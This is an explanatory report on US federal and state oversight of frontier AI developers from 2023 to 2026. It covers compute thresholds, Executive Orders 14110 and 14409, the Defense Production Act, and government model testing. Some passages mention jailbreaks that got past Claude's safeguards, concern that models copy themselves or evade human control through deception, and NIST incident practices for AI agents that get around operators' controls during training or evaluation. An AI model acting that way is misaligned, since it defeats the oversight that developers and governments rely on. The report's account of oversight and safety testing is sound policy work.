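# Government Oversight of Frontier AI Developers in the United States, 2023 to 2026

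## What counts as formal oversight, and which developers does it cover?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute written specifically for the safety of these models. The binding rules written for them come from the states. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The federal arrangements are voluntary. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, cites a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord, a one-page agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Several bills in Congress would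 impose binding duties, but none has passed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

Oversight is formal here when it rests on a legal power or duty, or at least on a written arrangement with a government body. A promise on a company's own website does not count. A voluntary practice can become formal when a law requires it. For some years the major developers voluntarily published safety frameworks (written accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks from their models). Since January, California's SB 53 has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one (quoted from AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). The framework may read much as it did before, but a company that ignores it now risks a civil penalty.

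### From promises to permits

The weakest instrument is a voluntary promise, such as the White House Accord. A company that breaks such a promise loses some goodwill.

A testing agreement requires a bit more: the developer contracts to send models to a government laboratory before release, though it can end the contract when it likes. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a similar arrangement in which companies may give officials 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes this arrangement as stopping short of licensing and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

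A duty to disclose requires a company to release information whether or not it wants to, as food manufacturers must list their ingredients. A duty to report incidents also sets a deadline, because officials need to hear of some events quickly. An airline, for example, must notify federal investigators immediately when one of its aircraft crashes. California's SB 53 imposes both duties. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

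Disclosure still relies on the company's own description of itself. An independent audit adds an outside check, as in finance, where publicly traded companies must pay an outside accounting firm to check their books. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition.

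An emergency order lets an official stop something already under way, as US aviation officials did in March 2019 when they grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, would give the Secretary of Commerce a comparable power over a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

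Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an official approves it, whereas an emergency power leaves the activity lawful until an official finds grounds to halt it. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. No American government licenses frontier models.

This ranking is rough, because a disclosure duty with a trivial fine may influence a company less than a promise to a government that is also a large customer. Officials can also act without a special statute. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

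### Who makes the rules, and who can undo them

How long an obligation lasts depends on who made it. A federal statute needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Democrats won control of both houses in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts them at 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, which is four senators short of ending debate and well short of an override. An article in the National Law Review therefore treats gridlock as a real possibility until the 2028 elections. The same obstacles make a statute hard to repeal, because repealing it takes another statute.

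An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies, and a president can issue or cancel one quickly. It can bind private companies only under authority the president already has, usually from an Act of Congress. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI developers, and cited the Defense Production Act, a statute about national defence supplies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

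Agency rules fall between the two. Congress gives an agency power over a subject. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final version that binds companies much as a statute does. To withdraw the rule, the agency must usually repeat this process and give reasons that will hold up in court, which can take a year or more.

A state statute must pass the state legislature and ordinarily needs the governor's signature. The president cannot revoke it by executive order, but the legislature can repeal it, a court can strike it down, and Congress can override it with federal law (pre-emption).

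Even so, the type of instrument and its maker tell a company only part of what it needs to know. The rest comes from putting the same six questions to every arrangement:

1. Whom does it cover?
2. What must they do?
3. Who checks?
4. Who can stop them?
5. What is the penalty?
6. Who can repeal it?

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It is still a bill, so it does not yet cover any developer. Most of the details here come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would cover companies whose system cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to shut the system down and report certain incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules and receive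 the reports, and it could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Only a later Act of Congress could repeal the law.

### The compute threshold

Thousands of firms build or adapt AI systems, but legislatures worried about catastrophe want to cover only a handful of them, preferably before they finish training a model. Most lawmakers identify these developers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set the threshold at 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department could define its own, and SB 53 uses the same figure. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

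For a language model, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text, each a word or part of a word, the developer feeds through it. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4 more. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) sets out the same breakdown. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They left out some smaller parts of the computation, such as those that grow with the length of the text the model handles at one time.

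Under the formula, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the threshold. Training the same model on half as many tokens takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below it. The formula also reproduces an official example. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that EU guidelines give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens.

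A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to whether it crosses the compute threshold, because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any given token. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts only the active parameters. On that basis, a model with 2 trillion parameters that activates 100 billion at a time would need 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the same 40 trillion tokens.

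Officials can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at its full rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, ten thousand chips would need about a year to reach 10^26. Training compute is appealing as a measure largely because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or its data. A developer also can't easily reduce the figure without weakening the model.

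Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the computing used in the main training run. They noted that later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total and that re-measuring every new version would be a nuisance. SB 53 requires the developer to add fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which the model practises tasks and training reinforces its successes) and other material modifications. Reinforcement learning takes more computing per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds about 4 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, because the model must first generate its practice answers and a reference copy must then process them. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on its main run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore exceeds California's threshold, though neither stage would exceed it alone.

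A small firm that fine-tunes another developer's very large model does not seem to become a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition depends on how much computing power the firm itself has used or intends to use. Since intended use counts, the duties can apply before training is finished.

### Why the number is only a proxy

Legislators care about compute because it helps predict risk, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the prediction takes several steps. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Each link is loose, and the last depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Executive Order 14110 partly allowed for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly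 on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

Better methods weaken the links further. If researchers find a way to get the same performance from half the computation, a model with the same abilities as the 1.2 × 10^26 model above would need only 6 × 10^25, and the law would not cover it. Heim and Koessler reply that this is ordinary progress, which arrives gradually and gives regulators time to adjust. That was a fair answer in 2024, but a year later Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reported that the correlation between the main training run and capability had already weakened. They pointed to models that spend more computation on each answer, and to training data generated by other models. Their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds*, shares its name with Heim and Koessler's paper. Heim co-wrote it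 too, and its advice had shifted towards counting all computation that directly contributes to a deployed model's parameters.

However, wider counting doesn't capture what happens after training. A developer can improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that a threshold that leaves out this computation may understate a model's real-world impact.

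Executive Order 14409 drops compute as the test for whether a model is "covered." Officials instead measure the model's cyber capability against a classified benchmark. This assesses the risk they worry about more directly, but it requires a model to test, whereas a developer can calculate a planned run's compute in advance. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders also have no good way to check where the threshold lies. Compute is better used as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rightly argues that a compute figure should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

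Someone also has to keep the coverage thresholds up to date. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, and the threshold will stay at 10^26 operations unless the legislature changes it.

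### Why newer laws also look at revenue

A fixed compute threshold gets cheaper to cross every year. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a 10^26-operation training run would cost about $70 million, using a price they call rather optimistic. They also cited research finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years. If that pace held, the same run would cost under $10 million by the early 2030s, so many firms that legislators did not have in mind could afford it.

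SB 53 therefore adds a second test, based on revenue. Every frontier developer must report critical incidents, but only a "large" one, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must write and follow a safety framework. Affiliates' revenue counts, so this requirement also applies to a small laboratory inside a giant company. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Legislators also raised the threshold from $100 million to answer the bill's opponents.

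Revenue is a decent guide to which developers can afford a compliance department, but a poor guide to which are dangerous. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and little revenue could train a model as capable as anyone's and still avoid the heavier duties. The legislature acknowledged something close to this in SB 53's opening findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

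Some legislators have preferred to count training costs. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power, according to another California Assembly analysis. The federal AI Kill Switch Act combines a similar cost test with a test of revenue from the system, which is narrower than California's test of the whole company's revenue. At Heim and Koessler's price, the 1.2 × 10^26 model in the example above would cost about $84 million, so it would cross California's compute threshold but fall outside the federal bill.

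Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that California's two tests cover five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article claims that no existing model comes close to 10^26, which is hard to reconcile with a list of companies that the law already covers. The count is best taken as a rough guess at which companies are rich and ambitious enough to qualify.

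## What did federal rules require between 2023 and January 2025?

At the start of 2023, no federal rule required a company to tell the government that it was training a frontier model. AI developers were subject to general law, like other businesses. A developer that lied to its customers risked a consumer-protection case, and a bank that used a model to reject borrowers still had to obey anti-discrimination laws. But no agency was responsible for tracking the most capable models, and officials might well learn about a new one from the company's announcement.

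The main federal guidance was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. The framework is voluntary, and NIST has no power to penalise companies that don't follow it. Several leading developers also made promises to the White House about testing and security that July, but those were voluntary too.

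President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, introduced the first federal reporting duty aimed at frontier AI developers. Subsections 4.2(a) and 4.2(b) establish the duty and take up less than one of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. Much of the order assigns work to federal agencies.

### What developers had to report

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from any company that was developing a potential "dual-use foundation model", or had shown that it intended to. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the order's official text, specifies what information the Secretary had to require.

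A company had to describe its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and who possessed the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and how it protected them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's permission. The company also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to misuse it to find its flaws, and explain what it had done to make the model safer.

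NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until then, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on four dangers:

- whether the model made it easier for terrorists or other non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and help exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
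- whether it could copy or spread itself.

Section 4.2 required companies to report test results, but its interim wording did not require them to run any tests. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no results to report. Section 4.2 also set no minimum safety standard, so a company with alarming results could still release the model as long as it reported them.

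The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that works in many contexts and performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to have these abilities. Safeguards added by the developer did not exempt a model, which was sensible because users often find ways around safeguards and a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards with further training.

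### Which models and data centres counted

A company can't be sure whether a planned model will meet that definition until it has trained and tested it, so in practice the order's compute thresholds (10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models) mattered more. The order counted integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid the duty by switching to integer arithmetic.

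Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre and networked at over 100 gigabits per second, and if it had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

A cluster running at the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, and at 40% of it the same run would take 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered data centres that could train a reportable model in about a month. At the rated speed of Nvidia's A100, the chip in Heim and Koessler's calculation above, a cluster would need about 320,000 chips to reach that threshold.

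Subsections 4.2(c) and 4.2(d) required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. Biden's message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, explains that these subsections responded to a continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The emergency, which President Obama had declared in 2015, gave the department access to the president's emergency economic powers. The duty on American developers rested instead on the Defense Production Act.

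### Why the Act allowed questions but no veto

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get what it needed from private industry. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts still in use. Under Title I, the president can make companies accept federal contracts and prioritize them over other work. Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of important goods. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers.

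One of those other powers comes from section 705, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code. When necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, the president may demand information and reports from any person, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of how well American industry can support the national defence.

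The Defense Production Act does not let officials decide whether a company may train or release a model. The president can use Title I to make companies fill government orders first, Title III to pay for more production, and section 705 to find out what a company is doing. The Act is mainly meant to increase industrial production, and the power to forbid a product would have to come from another law.

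Anyone who wilfully ignores a demand for information under section 705 faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. Such an order could make a developer file its report but would not stop a training run, because training a model did not violate the Act. The fine is very small compared with the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated a 10^26 run would cost, though the possibility of prison might concern an executive more.

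Section 705 also bars officials from publishing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully leaks such information faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to provide information.

### How the Commerce Department carried out the order

On 26 January 2024, two days before the Secretary of Commerce's deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau is best known for controlling exports, but it also surveys industries that matter to defence.

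The order called for ongoing information, which a single survey could not provide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) therefore announced a proposed rule on 9 September that would add regular AI reporting to its existing industrial survey regulations. The full proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later, with a month for public comment. It kept the main threshold but changed several other details.

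| | Executive Order 14110, until Commerce set its own terms | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
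| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Timing | Ongoing, with no fixed timetable | Every quarter |

Dropping the single-site condition could have brought in clusters spread across several buildings, but the faster network requirement excluded machines with slower connections. The rule also defined training to include fine-tuning, so a developer would have had to count it along with the main run.

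Besides asking about training, weights and red-team tests, the bureau proposed to ask for other information on safety and reliability, and on any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. It attributed this fourth category to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, but the order lists only three.

For example, a company planning in March 2025 to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations that September would have had to email the bureau by 15 April, because each notice covered plans for the following six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. The company could have started training in September as planned, whatever officials thought of its answers.

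A company could also have started training before it had to notify the government. If it decided on 1 May to start a run on 1 June, its next quarterly notice would not have been due until 15 July, six weeks after training began. That delay would be a serious flaw in a permit system, but it matters less in a survey meant to keep officials informed.

After filing a report, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It thought the thresholds covered at most 15 companies. Divided among 15, the total is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

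The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for views on the proposed rule's computing thresholds, its quarterly timetable, and how to store information that the bureau called extremely sensitive. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, submitted by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) questioned the reliance on computing thresholds.

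The bureau does not appear to have issued a final version. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Biden left office just over three months later. The quarterly timetable therefore never became binding. The January 2024 survey is the only data collection under the order that the bureau has publicly described.

### Who reported, and what happened to the answers

The bureau confirmed that it had collected information through the survey, but its proposal does not name any company or give the number of replies. It estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and said that all of them were well-resourced technology firms. That range is too wide to show whether the requirement applied to the whole frontier industry or to almost no one.

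The bureau also wrote that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less compute than the 10^26 threshold. If so, the early answers probably covered plans, security and data centres more than finished models above the threshold. Officials may have found this useful, since it is easier to prepare for a model while its developer is still planning it. Outsiders cannot tell how complete the answers were or whether anyone checked them. Section 705 allows inspections and sworn testimony, but the proposed rule relied on emailed notices and written replies.

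The bureau said it wanted the information to learn whether the government should encourage the development of particular models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence contractors, and whether the country needed to prepare for adversaries who might misuse them. The department does not appear to have published any account of decisions it made as a result. Confidentiality partly explains this, since developers would have been reluctant to describe their security to a bureau that might publish the details. However, the law would not obviously have prevented the department from publishing a summary that identified no company.

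### Did the order stretch the Act?

Critics objected that Biden had turned a law about supplying the military into a tool for regulating AI. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argues that the Act's wording is about making sure critical goods are available for national defence, and that past presidents mostly used it that way. Truman and Eisenhower gave priority to defence contracts, Ford sped up construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Trump ordered companies to make ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic.

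Mehra accepts the Act's use to speed up vaccine production because vaccines had no substitute. She rejects its use for meat-processing plants and baby formula, where shoppers had alternatives and the shortages did not threaten national defence. She also considers the AI order an improper use, because it treats AI partly as a speculative future danger and partly as a cause of present problems, such as job losses, that have no direct connection to national security. She doubted that the order would survive in court.

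Part of this argument is weak because it relies on the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Mehra quotes aims from them, such as labelling AI-generated content and reducing fraud, discrimination and disinformation, to show how far the reporting duty strayed from defence. Section 4.2(a) gives a narrower reason for the reports, which is to ensure that safe and reliable AI is available, including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress has included both homeland security and critical infrastructure protection in the Act's definition of national defence.

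In reply, the government cited its power to survey industry. The bureau already used section 705 to study sectors that matter to defence, asking companies about their production, finances, research and supply chains. It argued that military manufacturers were building AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and hard to attack. Mehra herself identifies section 705 as the plausible source of the order's authority.

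That reply is convincing for questions about computing clusters, security and who owns a model. Justifying the questions about biological weapons takes a longer chain of reasoning. The bureau argued that the government had to learn about dangerous capabilities so that it could decide whether to invest in countermeasures and prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use those capabilities. The government could reasonably want to know this, but asking about it is quite different from asking a shipyard how many hulls it can build in a year. The proposed rule's open-ended reporting would also have looked more like permanent supervision than an occasional study.

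The government had the better argument for the 2024 survey, because Section 705 is broad and the 2003 amendment refers specifically to industry studies. A court might have scrutinized the quarterly rule more closely, especially if officials had started using companies' answers to pressure them over releases. No court appears to have decided the question before the order was revoked.

### What the revocation ended

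President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, on subjects from climate policy to border security, and lists the AI order in a single line. A later section requires two White House officials to review all government actions taken under the cancelled orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

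Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". It required senior advisers to review all regulations, policies and other actions under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with that policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, and offer whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. The order also required an AI action plan within 180 days, and revisions within 60 days to two White House memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

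People often confuse Executive Order 14148, which revoked Biden's order, with Executive Order 14179, and the White House has made the same mistake. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179. But Executive Order 14179 already calls Biden's order "revoked", and Trump's March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), correctly credits Executive Order 14148.

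The instruction for the Commerce Department to require reports lapsed at once, so developers no longer had a continuing federal duty to report their training plans, how they protected and accounted for their model weights, or their red-team results. The order behind the proposed rule was also gone. Because the bureau had not finalized the rule, the new administration did not have to go through the slow process of repealing a regulation.

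Other measures did not end automatically when Trump revoked Biden's order. NIST's risk framework predated the order, and companies could keep using it. The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, also continued. Trump's letter to the Speaker confirmed that the 2015 cyber emergency, the basis for the proposed cloud rules, remained in effect. The 2024 survey answers remained confidential under section 705.

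A president could still order similar reports under the Defense Production Act without a new law, as long as the Act remains in force, because Trump's orders left agencies' statutory authority intact. The Act's main powers lapsed in October and November 2025 and, as of August 2026, were due to expire again on 30 September. The House Financial Services Committee has voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend them to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. The text of section 705 keeps that section in force for two years after the Act lapses, but a note in the U.S. Code also cites the Act's general expiry clause, so a company might dispute a demand made during those two years.

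The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 resemble those in Biden's order. But Trump did not revive the reporting duty, although the Defense Production Act was in force when he signed the order.

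## Does the government test models before release?

The federal government tests some frontier models before release, but only if their developers agree. Congress has passed no law requiring developers to submit models for testing or setting out what happens if a model does badly.

The Commerce Department has tested models since 2024 under agreements with individual companies. In 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a separate review for models with advanced cyber capabilities and gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency.

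### The AI Safety Institute's first tests

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Because no statute created the institute, it cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and a commerce secretary can rename it, change its job or close it without a vote in Congress. Congress still controls its funding.

The institute negotiated for access to models, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

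The institute published some results anyway. It and its British counterpart reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. The evaluators gave both models tasks in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and compared their scores with earlier models' scores. Of 40 public cybersecurity exercises, o1 solved 45%, while the best of the earlier models solved 35%. The American institute also tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) on Claude, and most of them worked.

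These findings were useful because outsiders could compare them with the companies' own accounts. But both models were already on the market when the reports appeared, and the institute had no power to make Anthropic fix the safeguards.

### A new name and more companies

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The new name omits the word "safety", but the centre continued to test models.

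The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then gave CAISI a leading role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, along with the job of studying Chinese models. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, an unofficial reference page, reports that the plan gives the centre 17 assignments. The plan also recommended that NIST build AI into the government's existing procedures for handling cyber incidents. That recommendation led to ten voluntary practices for developers in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the practices, which deal with AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or evaluation. For instance, developers should confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and should notify the government.

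On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Meta, which Brookings names among the companies that California's law covers, was not among the five developers with announced agreements.

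NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations. The centre has published only some of the results, so the figure does not show how thorough the tests were or whether any developer changed a model because of them.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. A publicly available model will usually refuse to write a program that breaks into a bank's computers, so evaluators learn little from it about what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. Testing a less restricted version gives them a better idea of the worst case. It also means the government holds, or has access to, a more dangerous version of the model than customers do.

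The centre has modest resources for this work. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, another unofficial page, gives an initial budget of $10 million, about a seventh of the cost Heim and Koessler estimated for a single training run of 10^26 operations. The centre does not appear to publish a staff count. Longterm Wiki lists six technical teams as of April 2026, including one for cyber and one for chemistry and biology.

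Outside partners do some of the testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

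CAISI can also test models with open weights without anyone's permission once they are released, because anyone can download them. According to NIST, it evaluated one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI needs an agreement only to test a model that a company keeps on its own computers, or any model before its release.

The centre may have published less about its findings as it gained access to more models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. In the autumn the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial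 intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The June order followed weeks of official concern about Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities. In late April, the White House's cyber office held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the risks of such models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), covers a different group of models.

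Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to create a review process. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. The process begins with the classified benchmark, and a model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

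The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered under the order, although CAISI might test it under one of its own agreements.

The director of the NSA makes the key decision, after consulting other Pentagon officials, the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The order is slightly unclear about what the director decides. It tells officials to determine the threshold for designating models, then gives "such a determination" to the director, which, read literally, means that the director sets the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets the order as giving the director the final word on designation, and stresses that the NSA, unlike NIST, is an intelligence agency. The two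 readings may have the same effect in practice, since the order names no other official to apply the threshold to individual models.

By contrast, the order does not mention CAISI. The three lead departments must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, and several other offices when they design the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult Commerce about designation. CAISI, the federal body with the most experience testing frontier models, therefore has no guaranteed say in which models are designated.

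Once the benchmark exists, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access. The order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders. The developer and the government can then jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

The partners are meant to use the model for defence. For example, a company that runs a power grid could use it to find and fix weaknesses in its software before criminals get access to an equally capable model. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need access to covered models.

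Some policy groups had wanted the government to choose developers for review, rather than individual models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), sent in May, argued that a system's abilities come from the underlying model, the computing power behind it and its "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. This is a fair objection to the White House's approach, because a model could fall below the threshold in June and exceed it in September after its developer built better tools around it, and the order does not call for a second test.

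### When the 30 days fall

Under the order, developers can give officials access to models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the order treats the government as the first trusted partner. The access period comes before the release to partners, which may be well before the public gets the model. Many news reports, including NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, instead describe it as a review before public release.

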